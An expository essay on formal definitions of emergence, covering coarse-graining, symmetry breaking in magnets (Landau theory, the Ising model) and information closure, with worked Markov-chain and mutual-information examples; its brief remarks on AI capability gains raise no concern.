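# Symmetry and hierarchy in formal definitions of emergence, and what they say about sudden capability gains in AI

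## What is emergence, and why define it formally?

Emergence occurs when a system of many interacting parts has properties and regularities that belong to the whole and that people can study without following each part. A tornado, for example, depends at every moment on the air, dust and debris that make it up, but it would still be the same tornado if it lost any one grain of dust, and a person can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* treats these two features, dependence on the parts and autonomy from them, as the general notion of emergence.

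John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that the behaviour of living things is not a simple sum of the influences of their elements. George Henry Lewes gave this position its name in 1875, and C. D. Broad worked out its fullest early version in 1925. Interest faded as quantum chemistry and molecular biology blurred the boundaries between neighbouring sciences, then revived from the 1970s with the study of non-linear complex systems. Physicists, biologists and sociologists now use the word "emergence", and AI researchers apply it to abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have.

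### A gas in a box

In classical mechanics, the microstate of a gas is the position and momentum of every molecule, six numbers for each. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so its microstate contains more than 10²³ numbers, which nobody could measure or store. When a piston halves the volume at constant temperature, the pressure doubles whatever the individual molecules are doing, so an engineer can predict the change using almost none of those numbers.

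Pressure and temperature are macroscopic variables: quantities that one computes from the microstate and that discard most of its detail. Abbas Rizi (2026), in *What is emergence, after all?*, gives a formula that shows when such a variable is worth having. With m for the mass of a molecule, ⟨v²⟩ for the average squared speed and N for the number of molecules, the temperature is

T = ⅓ m⟨v²⟩ (1 ± 1/√N),

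in units that set Boltzmann's constant to one. The term 1/√N gives the relative size of the random fluctuations. For a hundred molecules it is 10%, and temperature is a blurry notion. For a litre of air it is below one part in a hundred billion. A single molecule has no temperature at all.

A coarse-graining is a rule that groups microstates and keeps only which group the system is in. In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, the complexity researcher Fernando Rosas (2025) writes Xₜ for the microstate at time t, φ for the rule, and Zₜ = φ(Xₜ) for the result. Many microstates share one value of Z, just as many arrangements of molecules share one pressure. A level is the description of the system that one coarse-graining gives.

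Most ways of discarding detail about a system are useless for predicting its behaviour. Sean Carroll and Parola (2024) point out in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* that if we keep a particle's position but discard its momentum, we can no longer predict even its next position. Yet we can predict the Earth's path around the Sun from only the position and momentum of its centre of mass, discarding everything else about its atoms, given the same data for the other bodies in the solar system. Most formal accounts of emergence try to capture the special fact that a few well-chosen numbers can be enough to predict a system's behaviour.

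Any coarse-graining also produces a relation that philosophers call supervenience, meaning that no two systems can differ macroscopically without also differing microscopically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must match the original in shape, weight and arrangement of colours, since these supervene on the microphysical detail, but it need not match in price. Similarly, the pressure of the gas cannot change unless the position or momentum of some molecule changes, though the molecules constantly rearrange themselves at the same pressure. The relation therefore holds in one direction only. It follows from Zₜ = φ(Xₜ), because a function cannot return two different values for the same input. Supervenience is too easily satisfied to serve as a test of emergence,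 since every coarse-graining has it, including the one that keeps positions and discards momenta. It guarantees that the whole depends on the parts but does not settle whether the whole is also autonomous.

### Weak and strong emergence

The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent when those truths are merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. His example of weak emergence comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbours. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, which few people would guess from the rule but anyone can derive by working through the steps. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. Carroll and Parola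 find strong emergence hard to reconcile with physics, because a brain consists of particles whose behaviour quantum field theory predicts, and those predictions would have to fail in the brain. This objection is stronger against emergent *behaviour* than against Chalmers's own position, which allows for a new quality that does not alter any electron's path. The dispute need not be settled here, because the formal definitions in the following sections concern weak emergence, which Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, called an innocent form. They start from complete microscopic dynamics and identify which coarse-grainings of it behave well, so everything at the higher level follows, in principle, from the lower one.

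### Senses that come apart

Ross McKenzie's survey across the sciences, *Emergence* (2025, revised July 2026), finds no consensus about what emergence is, how to define it or why it matters. McKenzie picks one defining characteristic, lists twelve others that people associate with the word, and suggests that the concept may be like Wittgenstein's example of a game, where the cases overlap without sharing any single feature. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) reports the same difficulty in engineering and the social sciences. Rizi compares the word, as many papers use it, to the tall grass that a drawing teacher sketched over a horse's legs because he could not draw hooves.

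Informally, "emergence" can mean surprise, novelty, abruptness, or a whole unlike its parts. Some cases fit one of these senses but not another, so the senses are distinct even though they can sound alike.

*Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, by Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, proposes a test for emergence that requires surprise. A designer specifies local interactions in one language, an observer who knows the design describes the global behaviour in another, and the link between the two must be non-obvious enough to surprise the observer. The paper applies the test to simulated birds that follow three steering rules: avoid crowding, match the neighbours' heading, and move toward the neighbours' average position. The birds form flocks that part around obstacles and reunite. In 1987 this was a clear case of emergence. Ronald and colleagues conceded that, by the time they proposed the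 test, one could argue that the unchanged simulation no longer passed, because computer graphics had made the technique routine.

Defining emergence by unpredictability instead of surprise does not help much. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a notebook entry also titled *Emergent Properties*, objects that such a definition makes emergence depend on what people happened to notice first. McKenzie's history of condensed matter physics provides an example. Experimenters found superconductivity before any theorist had predicted it, whereas theorists did predict Bose–Einstein condensation in dilute gases, a state in which very cold atoms behave collectively as one quantum object. On a strict reading, superconductivity would be emergent and condensation would not, because only condensation was predicted before it was observed.

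Novelty can mean that an observer needs a new category to describe what a system does. The roboticist Luc Steels built a robot with two behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, which together made it follow walls. Steels called the wall-following emergent because the robot did not sense whether it was keeping an equal distance from the wall, and no controller used that category. Ronald and colleagues disagreed because anyone who knows the two behaviours can readily deduce that the robot will follow walls, so in their view the description is new but the result is not surprising.

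McKenzie's criterion for emergence is novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its individual parts lack. The shininess of solid gold is emergent, for example, because a single gold atom is not shiny. This criterion is clear but broad. Chalmers remarks that filing cabinets and decks of cards would have plenty of emergent properties in this sense. Its boundary is also less firm than it looks. McKenzie excludes volume because the volume of the whole is the sum of the volumes of the parts, while Shalizi counts both volume and pressure as emergent in the loose sense and asks why anyone should care.

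A change can be abrupt without being a change of kind. When water boils at ordinary pressure, its density drops suddenly and enormously. Yet McKenzie notes that a liquid and a gas differ only in degree, and that varying temperature and pressure together can turn a liquid into a gas without any jump. Glasses, by contrast, acquire qualitatively new properties through a smooth crossover as they cool. Chalmers discusses an awkward case, which he credits to Douglas Hofstadter, of a computer operating system that overloads at around 35 users. People readily call this threshold emergent, but Chalmers could not easily fit it to the definition he liked best, on which simple mechanisms combine in simple ways to produce something complex and interesting. Rizi calls the abilities that language models gain with scale a digital analogue of temperature. Temperature is a good analogy for a property that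 the parts lack, but a poor one for a sudden onset, because its fluctuations shrink gradually, as 1/√N, with no threshold.

### What a formal definition has to supply

Gas pressure is among the best examples of a higher-level description that works, even though it does not surprise anyone who has learned some physics and does not appear suddenly. A formal definition of emergence should therefore include a test of whether a description works. Some descriptions should fail the test, and the test should not depend on how anyone feels about the result.

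Carroll and Parola offer a simple formal definition. They treat a theory as a set of states together with a rule for how states evolve. One can evolve a microstate and then coarse-grain it, or coarse-grain it first and then evolve the result by a macroscopic rule. If both routes always end in the same macroscopic state, the macroscopic theory emerges from the microscopic one. They allow the match to be approximate and to hold only within some domain.

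A dial with four positions shows how the test can fail. The hand moves one position at each tick, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. Suppose an observer records only whether the position is odd or even. Odd always leads to even and even to odd, so the coarse description has a rule of its own and passes. Now suppose the observer records only whether the hand is in the half {1, 2} or the half {3, 4}. From position 1 the hand stays in its half, and from position 2 it leaves. No rule that takes the present half alone can give the next half, and the description fails. Both groupings sort four positions into two pairs, and both supervene on the position of the hand. Only the dynamics separates them. (An observer who also remembered the previous half could work out the next one. Definitions differ on whether to allow such memory, and Rosas's criterion, information closure, does allow it.)

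A level can pass this test and still be uninteresting. Liu and Zhang (2026) observe in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that lumping every microstate into a single group also satisfies conditions of this kind, since a description with one state predicts itself perfectly but contains no information. They therefore also require some chosen attribute to improve at the coarser level. In one example, they merge the 450 nodes of a network into 9 communities and compare three measures of how tightly connected the network is before and after. All three rise for one network but fall for another coarse-grained to the same degree, so the second shows no emergence relative to those measures.

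Liu and Zhang call their criterion observer-dependent because the answer changes with the coarse-graining and the attribute being examined. This dependence is much milder than the one in the flocking case, because two people who agree on the grouping and the attribute must reach the same verdict, however familiar the system is to either of them. Liu and Zhang list five quantities that existing theories use to detect emergence and note that these can rank the same system differently, so the choice of attribute still matters a good deal. A formal definition removes the argument about surprise, but people can still disagree about which quantity should be called emergence.

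Carroll and Parola also try to keep what is reasonable in the idea that emergence involves surprise. They ask how short a computer program for the coarse-graining could be. A single formula is enough for the centre of mass, but a rule for identifying gliders in the Game of Life can't be much shorter than a list of the cell patterns that count as gliders. Long, incompressible rules like this tend to accompany behaviour that people find unexpected. The length of the shortest program doesn't depend on the observer, although no general procedure can compute it exactly.

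### Chance, information and symmetry

Unlike the dial, most systems of interest are not deterministic, so the definitions need a way to describe random change and a way to measure how much one thing helps to predict another. Accounts that trace levels to symmetry also need some group theory. Small examples can introduce all three.

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. For example, a switch that is either on or off might keep its position each minute with probability 0.9 and flip with probability 0.1, no matter how long it has been on. The probability that it is in the same position two minutes later is 0.82, because it can either stay put twice (0.81) or flip and flip back (0.01). Carroll and Parola note that when history does matter, as with a person whose past shapes their present behaviour, one can usually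 still use a Markov chain by including the memory of that history in the present state.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values, and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In the long run the switch is on half the time, so an observer who knows nothing about it has one full bit of uncertainty about its next position. An observer who knows its present position has only 0.47 bits left. The mutual information between present and next position is the difference, 0.53 bits. If the switch flipped with probability one half, the present would be no guide to the future and the figure would be zero. If it never flipped, or always did, the figure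 would be exactly one bit.

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves something unchanged. An equilateral triangle has six: doing nothing, rotating by 120 or 240 degrees, and reflecting across each of the three lines from a corner to the middle of the opposite side. Performing any two in succession has the same effect as performing one of the six, and each has one among the six that undoes it. A set of transformations with these two properties is a group, and mathematicians call this one D₃.

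If each corner of the triangle is painted black or white, there are eight possible colourings, which can stand in for the microstates of a very small system. The transformations in D₃ turn some colourings into others. For instance, rotating a triangle with one black corner gives a triangle with a different black corner. An orbit is a set of all the states that a group can turn into one another. Under D₃ the eight colourings fall into four orbits, with zero, one, two or three black corners. Recording only the triangle's orbit therefore means recording the number of black corners but not their positions. In this way, a group of symmetries provides a coarse-graining, and the resulting macroscopic variable is one that a person might well have chosen anyway. Similarly, exchanging two identical molecules in the gas changes the microstate but not the pressure.

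A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. "Do nothing" together with the reflection that fixes the top corner is a subgroup of D₃. It can swap the two bottom corners but cannot move the top one, so it sorts the colourings into six orbits instead of four. Each of the six is determined by the colour of the top corner and the number of black corners below. The orbits of the full group are unions of these smaller ones, so a larger group gives either a coarser description or the same one. The three rotations (counting "do nothing" as a rotation by zero) also form a subgroup, and although there are only three of them, they still produce the same four orbits as all six symmetries.

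Rosas also uses D₃ for his simplest illustration, on a Markov chain with six states. The painted triangle has no dynamics yet, so we can't tell whether the current number of black corners would predict the number later. A particular colouring also need not share all the symmetries of the triangle. All six transformations leave an all-white triangle unchanged, but if one corner is black, only doing nothing and reflecting across the line through that corner leave it unchanged.

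## How does breaking a symmetry create a new level of description?

A physical system can have less symmetry than the laws that govern it, just as a painted triangle can have less symmetry than a bare one. When the system's less symmetric state is stable, physicists call the mismatch spontaneous symmetry breaking. Beekman, Rademaker and van Wezel (2019), in *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking*, give the example of a rock. The laws of motion in empty space don't single out any position, but a rock always sits in some particular place, and moving it gives a different state with the same energy. A system that loses some symmetries may keep others, and the transformations that still leave it unchanged form a subgroup of the original symmetry group.

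The physicist Philip Anderson used this fact to argue that large systems need concepts of their own, even though they obey the same basic laws as small ones.

### Anderson's argument

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) fully accepts reductionism, the view that one set of basic laws governs all matter. He rejects what he calls the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the universe from them. He was arguing against a common division of research into "intensive" work, which seeks fundamental laws, and "extensive" work, which explains phenomena by laws already known. He had heard a leading materials scientist cite this division at a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter physics, telling the participants that there were few or no such problems.

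Anderson arranges the sciences in a rough hierarchy, with many-body physics below chemistry, chemistry below molecular biology, and so on up to the social sciences. The things each science studies obey the laws of the science below, but he argues that each step up still requires new laws and concepts: "Psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry." To show how an increase in size alone can have this effect, he compares progressively larger systems.

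The series begins with ammonia, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen is slightly negative and the hydrogens slightly positive, so the pyramid should have an electric dipole moment, meaning a separation of charge that points in a definite direction. Anderson found this strange as a graduate student, because his professor was teaching that no stationary state (one that does not change in time) has a dipole moment. The professor was right, because the pyramid is not stationary. The nitrogen tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens and turns the molecule inside out about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second. Only an equal quantum mixture of the two pyramids is stationary, and that mixture has the full symmetry of the laws and no dipole moment.

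Heavier molecules invert more slowly. Hydrogen phosphide has twice the mass of ammonia and inverts at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had seen phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, invert at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never invert at normal temperatures, and living organisms make them all with the same handedness. A chemist who synthesises sugar near equilibrium gets left- and right-handed forms in equal numbers, so the symmetry survives in the average over molecules even though each molecule has lost it. In a ferroelectric crystal, the average loses the symmetry too, because the whole crystal has a dipole moment pointing one way. The opposite direction has exactly the same energy, but no thermal or quantum disturbance would reverse the crystal within the age of the universe.

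The same laws apply throughout this series, but the time a system takes to reach its mirror image grows from a fraction of a nanosecond to longer than the age of the universe. At the large end, any description of the crystal has to include the direction of its dipole moment. Anderson thinks such facts matter even for ammonia, and he challenges readers to predict its inversion from quantum mechanics without using the molecule's pyramid shape, which no stationary state has.

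Anderson's other main example is superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold metals. Physicists knew every fundamental law they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did. This is good evidence that constructing an explanation from fundamental laws is hard, and Anderson mostly claims no more than that. It is weaker evidence that doing so is impossible, since somebody eventually succeeded.

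### The magnet

The idea that ordered matter has a broken symmetry predates Anderson's work. In the abstract for a colloquium at Columbia University, he credited Lev Landau and Laszlo Tisza with treating magnetism this way, and described his own step as realising that symmetry breaking also affects how a system moves. Landau's treatment is simple enough to work through by hand.

The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of N atoms, each with a "spin" that points up or down. Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. The model has a symmetry because flipping every spin at once doesn't change which neighbours agree, so the energy stays the same. Let m be the number of up spins minus the number of down spins, divided by N. At high temperature, thermal agitation keeps the spins disordered and m is close to zero. Below a critical temperature Tc, most of the spins line up and m becomes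 clearly positive or negative.

At a fixed temperature T, the most probable value of m is the one with the lowest free energy, a quantity that combines the energy of the arrangements with the number of arrangements that share that m. Near Tc, where m is small, Landau writes the free energy per spin as the first few terms of a power series:

F(m) = a(T − Tc)m² + bm⁴,

with a and b positive. Odd powers such as m³ cannot appear, because flipping every spin turns m into −m and must leave F the same. To find the minima, set the slope to zero:

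dF/dm = 2a(T − Tc)m + 4bm³ = 2m[a(T − Tc) + 2bm²] = 0.

Above Tc the bracket is always positive, so the only solution is m = 0. Below Tc the bracket can vanish, which gives two more solutions:

m = ±√(a(Tc − T)/2b).

With a = b = 1, Tc = 1.5 and T = 1, the free energy is −0.5m² + m⁴ and the new solutions are m = ±0.5. F is −0.0625 at these solutions and zero at m = 0, so the old minimum has become a hump between two valleys. A magnet in either valley lacks the symmetry that the curve still has.

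The quantity m is an order parameter, a macroscopic variable that is zero in the symmetric phase and nonzero once the symmetry is broken. In this example it grows smoothly. Reducing Tc − T from 0.5 to 0.005 reduces m from 0.5 to 0.05, and m reaches zero at Tc without a jump, although its graph against temperature becomes vertical there. Physicists call this a continuous transition. In a first-order transition, such as freezing, the order parameter does jump. Beekman and colleagues reproduce this by letting the fourth-power term become negative and adding a sixth-power term:

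F(m) = ½m² + ¼um⁴ + ⅙m⁶.

As u falls below −2, two extra valleys appear away from zero. At u ≈ −2.31 they become deeper than the one at zero, so the lowest point jumps from m = 0 to m ≈ ±1.3. The order parameter can therefore change either gradually or suddenly when a symmetry breaks.

Landau's formula ignores local fluctuations, which sometimes makes its predictions badly wrong. McKenzie notes that theories of this kind predict a transition in a one-dimensional chain of spins, where none happens at any temperature above zero. For two- and three-dimensional grids they correctly predict a transition but give the wrong rate at which m grows. Many scientists doubted that forces between neighbours alone could order an entire grid until Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model exactly in 1944.

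### From an order parameter to a level

Above Tc, the small random value of m at one moment is no guide to its sign much later. Below Tc, a large magnet that points up today will point up tomorrow, so its present sign carries almost a full bit of information about its future sign. This is the most direct sense in which a broken symmetry can create a new level of description. It makes a macroscopic variable last long enough to be worth recording. (Rosas's levels come instead from symmetries that the dynamics preserves, and grouping each arrangement of spins with its flipped twin would discard the very sign that matters here.)

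A physicist studying a magnet that points up can also ignore the states in which it points down. Beekman and colleagues describe this as effectively restricting the system to a small part of its possible states, with simpler effective rules of its own.

Broken symmetry also produces what Anderson calls rigidity. The atoms of a crystal have lower energy when they keep fixed positions relative to one another, so a push on one side moves the whole crystal. Sound waves in the crystal are another consequence, and Anderson sees a deep analogy with how current flows in a superconductor. In each case, the useful description covers the collective arrangement and mostly omits the individual atoms.

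### Spontaneous and explicit breaking

An external magnetic field can also make a magnet point up. A field of strength h adds a term −hm to the free energy per spin, so the up and down states have different free energies. Physicists call this explicit breaking, because the asymmetry is already in the equations.

The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because something must select a direction in the spontaneous case too. In the numerical example, a weak field h makes the up valley deeper than the down valley by about h per spin, or Nh for the whole magnet. At T = 1, with Boltzmann's constant set to one, up is then more likely than down by a factor of about e^(Nh). A field of only 10/N favours up by about 22,000 to one. For 10²² spins, that field is 10⁻²¹, too weak to noticeably affect any single spin. *Quantum spin systems versus Schroedinger operators* (2018) accordingly counts breaking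 as spontaneous only if the perturbation is small and vanishes in the limit of a large system.

Beekman and colleagues make a similar estimate for the position of a cubic centimetre of iron. In empty space, the lowest-energy quantum state of such a crystal is spread evenly over all of space. But a restoring force of about 10⁻²¹ newtons at a displacement of one centimetre, near the limit of what can be measured, would confine the crystal's centre of mass to about 2 × 10⁻¹² metres, a hundredth of the lattice spacing.

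The magnet's average m depends on the order in which one takes two limits. If the field goes to zero while N is finite, the average is exactly zero at every temperature, however large N then becomes, because each arrangement of spins has the same energy, and so the same probability, as the arrangement with every spin flipped. If N goes to infinity first and the field then goes to zero, m stays at 0.5.

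A strict phase transition needs an infinite system for a related reason. The thermodynamic properties of a finite magnet come from a sum of finitely many smooth functions of temperature, and such a sum cannot have a kink or jump. *Effects of symmetry breaking in finite quantum systems* (2013) therefore classifies most transitions in finite systems as crossovers, which are rapid but smooth.

No real magnet is infinite, and physicists disagree about what follows from this. McKenzie writes that a finite number of spins has no spontaneous symmetry breaking, whereas Beekman and colleagues regard the infinite limit as an idealisation and hold that even fairly small objects break symmetries in practice. Both views can be reasonable because the time a magnet takes to flip grows so quickly with its size. To reverse all at once, the magnet in the example must cross the hump at m = 0, a barrier of 0.0625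 per spin. The typical wait grows roughly as e^(0.0625N), which is a factor of about 500 for 100 spins and more than 10²⁷ for 1,000. (Real magnets can reverse over a lower barrier, by growing a patch of flipped spins that spreads, but that barrier also rises with size.) A small magnetic particle therefore keeps its direction briefly, while a large magnet keeps it for longer than anyone could wait. This gradual version of symmetry breaking seems to me a better account of when a higher-level description becomes useful than one that only an infinite object could satisfy.

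Anderson and other physicists disagreed about whether some magnets are cases of broken symmetry, though the dispute was mainly about how to use the term. The Ising model allows spins only two directions, but in many real magnets they can point any way. In *Broken Symmetry Can't Compare with Ferromagnets* (1990), an exchange of letters with the physicists Paul Langacker and Alfred Mann, Anderson denied that such a magnet is a true case of broken symmetry. Its total magnetisation does not change with time, so even a small magnet at zero temperature can stay aligned. An antiferromagnet, in which neighbouring spins alternate, must be large to keep its pattern. Langacker and Mann accepted the distinction but replied that their usage was common in textbooks. Rudolf Peierls wrote to the same magazine in 1991 that several lowest-energy states and a symmetry-breaking order parameter are typical of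 many cases of broken symmetry.

### Three conjectures about emergence

Moon and LaRock (2017), in *On emergence from the perspective of physical science*, tried to turn Anderson's argument into an account of emergence. They propose three conjectures:

- A. A system whose parts belong to the whole, while the whole does not belong to the parts, can have novel properties at the macroscopic level. Moon and LaRock call this one-way relation a broken symmetry of membership.
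- B. Spontaneous symmetry breaking is a novel macroscopic property that microscopic laws and properties cannot explain.
- C. Hysteresis, the dependence of a system's present state on its history, accompanies every phase transition.

Proving B would also prove A by providing an example of a novel property. Moon and LaRock also think C would help prove B, because it would then be enough to show that hysteresis is emergent. They leave open whether there is enough evidence to consider the conjectures proven.

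Conjecture A uses "symmetry" in a different sense from the other two. In any collection, even a filing cabinet, the members belong to the collection and not the reverse, however they behave. Because this asymmetry is present in both magnets and heaps, it cannot distinguish between them.

The case for B rests on the principle of minimum energy. Moon and LaRock argue that the symmetric equations do not determine which state a magnet adopts below Tc, and that physicists need this principle as an independent law. But Landau's calculation minimises the same function above and below Tc, so the transition introduces no new law. Statistical mechanics also explains why the minimum matters, since the most probable value of m is the one with the lowest free energy. Onsager's solution is also a difficulty for B, because it derives the transition from the interactions between neighbouring spins alone.

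George Ellis defends a claim close to B in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020). He argues that the large-scale behaviour of a solid cannot be derived from its microscopic dynamics, even in principle, because the dynamics has a symmetry that the behaviour lacks. In a footnote, he allows an exception when the coarse-graining breaks the symmetry. The magnet example suggests that the obstacle is smaller than Ellis supposes. A symmetric theory can predict that m will be either 0.5 or −0.5, and that pair of outcomes is as symmetric as the theory. The theory cannot predict which one will occur, but that depends on microscopic facts, namely a tiny stray field or a difference in the starting arrangement.

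Moon and LaRock appeal to Pierre Curie's principle that any asymmetry in an effect must already be present in its causes. They look for the missing asymmetry in the relation between parts and whole, but a stray field of order 1/N would satisfy the principle without that relation.

Conjecture C, which Moon and LaRock take from Yuri Mnyukh, is too broad. Hysteresis is common at first-order transitions, where a system can remain in the old valley after a deeper one has appeared. Very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point. The magnet above shows no such delay as the temperature passes through Tc, because the single valley at m = 0 turns smoothly into two. Moon and LaRock's own example does have hysteresis, but it is a magnet already below Tc in a field that reverses. At T = 1, a magnet pointing up can stay that way until the opposing field reaches about 0.19. This is a property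 of the ordered phase and does not show that the transition into that phase has hysteresis.

### Emergence without a broken symmetry

Boiling breaks no symmetry, because the molecules have no preferred positions or directions in either the liquid or the gas. Beekman and colleagues can still apply Landau's method by using density as the order parameter, but the liquid and gas densities are not mirror images, unlike m = 0.5 and m = −0.5. A liquid can turn into a gas without a jump in density because the line that separates the two on a chart of pressure and temperature ends at a critical point. A boundary between phases with different symmetries could not end this way, because a symmetry is either present or absent.

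McKenzie considers liquid and gas different only in degree, and so does not count boiling as emergence. A gas in a box is a harder case for definitions of emergence based on broken symmetry, because its macroscopic description works even though the gas breaks no symmetry. Anderson set liquids, gases and glasses aside when he discussed broken symmetry. He also doubted how far the idea applied beyond physics. At higher levels of the hierarchy, he wrote, people must at some point stop talking about decreasing symmetry and talk about increasing complication instead, and there might be no useful parallel between simple many-body systems and cultural ones.

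Some phases of matter have novel properties but fall outside Landau's scheme. According to McKenzie, physicists believed until a few decades ago that the scheme classified every state of matter. The quantum Hall effect showed that it doesn't. The effect occurs when electrons move in a thin layer with a strong magnetic field perpendicular to it. The Hall conductivity, which relates the current to a voltage across its path, then takes only certain fixed values. Beekman and colleagues explain that phases with different values have the same symmetry, and that no local measurement gives an order parameter that distinguishes them. The phases differ in a topological invariant, a number that depends on the whole system and that local disturbances cannot change. In the fractional version of the effect, the electrons collectively produce excitations that behave like particles with a fraction of an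 electron's charge. No electron has such a charge, so these excitations are novel by McKenzie's criterion.

A broken symmetry is also not enough for emergence. Beekman and colleagues introduce the subject with a pencil balanced on its tip. The upright pencil looks the same from every side, but when it falls, it has to fall in some direction. This breaks the symmetry, but the model contains only one rigid body, with no interacting parts from which a higher level could arise. The fallen pencil's direction and a magnet's direction both persist, but only the magnet's direction summarises the behaviour of many parts.

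## When does a higher level obey laws of its own?

A large magnet keeps its direction long enough for the direction to be worth recording, but a variable can persist without following a law of its own. It follows its own law only if its past predicts its future and the microscopic details that coarse-graining discards would not improve the prediction. Researchers call this property information closure. McKenzie considers a layer of nature well defined if it has closure, and Rosas defines an emergent level as one that has closure.

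### The definition

A coarse-graining Zₜ = φ(Xₜ) is informationally closed when

I(past of X; future of Z) − I(past of Z; future of Z) = 0.

The past of X is the sequence of microstates up to and including the present one, and the past of Z is the matching sequence of macroscopic values. The future of Z is the next L macroscopic values, and the equation must hold for every L and every time t. The first term is the number of bits that a complete microscopic record gives about the level's future, and the second is the number from the macroscopic record. Their difference can't be negative, because applying φ to the microscopic record gives the macroscopic one.

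For the same reason, the difference equals the conditional mutual information I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z), which measures how much the microscopic record adds to a forecast of Z for someone who already has the macroscopic record. If it adds nothing, both records give the same probabilities for every possible future of the level. A closed level can still be very hard to predict, as long as knowing every past microstate would not make it easier.

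*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) traces the condition to a 2006 paper by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues, who wanted to measure how autonomous an organism is from its environment. They called a system closed if knowing the environment's past did not improve predictions of the system's next state based on the system's own past. *Autonomy* (2008) starts from the same division between system and environment. Later researchers replaced the environment with the system's own microscopic description.

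*Dynamical independence* (Barnett and Seth, 2023) uses this version as a criterion of emergence. It measures how far a level is from closure by the transfer entropy from the microscopic process to the macroscopic one, which is how much the microscopic past improves the prediction of the next macroscopic value. A level is dynamically independent when this transfer entropy is zero. For a coarse-graining, the transfer entropy is the gap in the equation above with L = 1. If that gap is zero at every time, the gap for longer futures is also zero, because a forecast of L steps is a chain of one-step forecasts. Dynamical independence and information closure are therefore the same condition for coarse-grainings.

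In Barnett and Seth's example of a galaxy, the average position and total momentum of the stars perfectly predict their own future values, without data on individual stars. Barnett and Seth also show that the transfer entropy from a level to its microscopic parts is always zero, because the microscopic record already contains the macroscopic one. A closed level therefore has no extra "downward" influence on its parts, which fits weak emergence.

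James and Barnett (2015), in *Information Flows?*, argue that transfer entropy doesn't measure a flow of information from one process to another, despite its name (this is Nix Barnett, not the Lionel Barnett of dynamical independence). Suppose that a level's next value is 1 if its present value differs from a hidden random bit, and 0 if they match. The transfer entropy from the hidden bit is one full bit, yet neither the hidden bit nor the present value alone gives any information about the next value. Only the pair is informative, so one can't attribute the information to either source. A gap in closure shows that microscopic detail would improve a prediction, but not that the detail on its own drives the level.

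### A four-state example

Consider a Markov chain with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable, and from any of them the system moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each. If the system is in state 4, it stays there. The system starts in each state with probability 1/4, and these probabilities stay the same at every later step.

Suppose first that an observer records only whether the system is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p is

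H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The system is in {4} a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about the next group is H(1/4) = 0.811 bits. The system never moves between groups, so knowing the present group removes all of this uncertainty, and knowing the exact state can't remove more. Both terms are 0.811 bits, so the gap is zero. Rosas and colleagues point out that any quantity that never changes is closed in this way.

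Suppose the observer records {1, 4} or {2, 3} instead. The system spends half its time in each group, so the uncertainty about the next group is one bit. If the present state is 1, 2 or 3, the next group is {1, 4} with probability 1/3, which leaves H(1/3) = 0.918 bits of uncertainty even when the observer knows the exact state. State 4 leaves none. The average is ¾ × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so the exact state gives 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits of information about the next group.

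An observer who knows only that the system is in {1, 4} can't tell state 1 from state 4, so the probability of staying in {1, 4} is ½ × ⅓ + ½ × 1 = ⅔. From {2, 3}, the probability of moving to {1, 4} is ⅓. Either way, 0.918 bits of uncertainty remain about the next group, and knowing the current group gives only 0.082 bits of information about it.

| Grouping | Information from the exact state | Information from the group | One-step gap |
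|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4} | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits | 0 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 0.311 bits | 0.082 bits | 0.230 bits |

These figures use only the present group, but the definition allows the observer to use the whole past. With the grouping {1, 4} and {2, 3}, the past helps a lot, because a single visit to {2, 3} rules out state 4 forever and a long unbroken run in {1, 4} makes state 4 almost certain. The gap falls to 0.140 bits if the observer remembers the last two groups instead of one, to 0.073 with three, and to 0.034 with four. It tends to zero as the record grows.

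This grouping is therefore closed if the chain has been running forever, but not if the chain started at a definite moment, because the record is then always finite. An observer can tell from the long record whether the system is in state 4, which an observer of {1, 2, 3} and {4} would have seen at once.

### Lumpability

An older condition from the theory of Markov chains allows no memory. A grouping is lumpable if all microstates in the same group have the same total probability of moving into any given group. The groups then form a Markov chain of their own, whatever the starting probabilities. The grouping {1, 2, 3} and {4} is lumpable, because states 1, 2 and 3 all stay in their group with probability 1. The grouping {1, 4} and {2, 3} is not, because the probability of moving into {1, 4} is 1/3 from state 1 but 1 from state 4.

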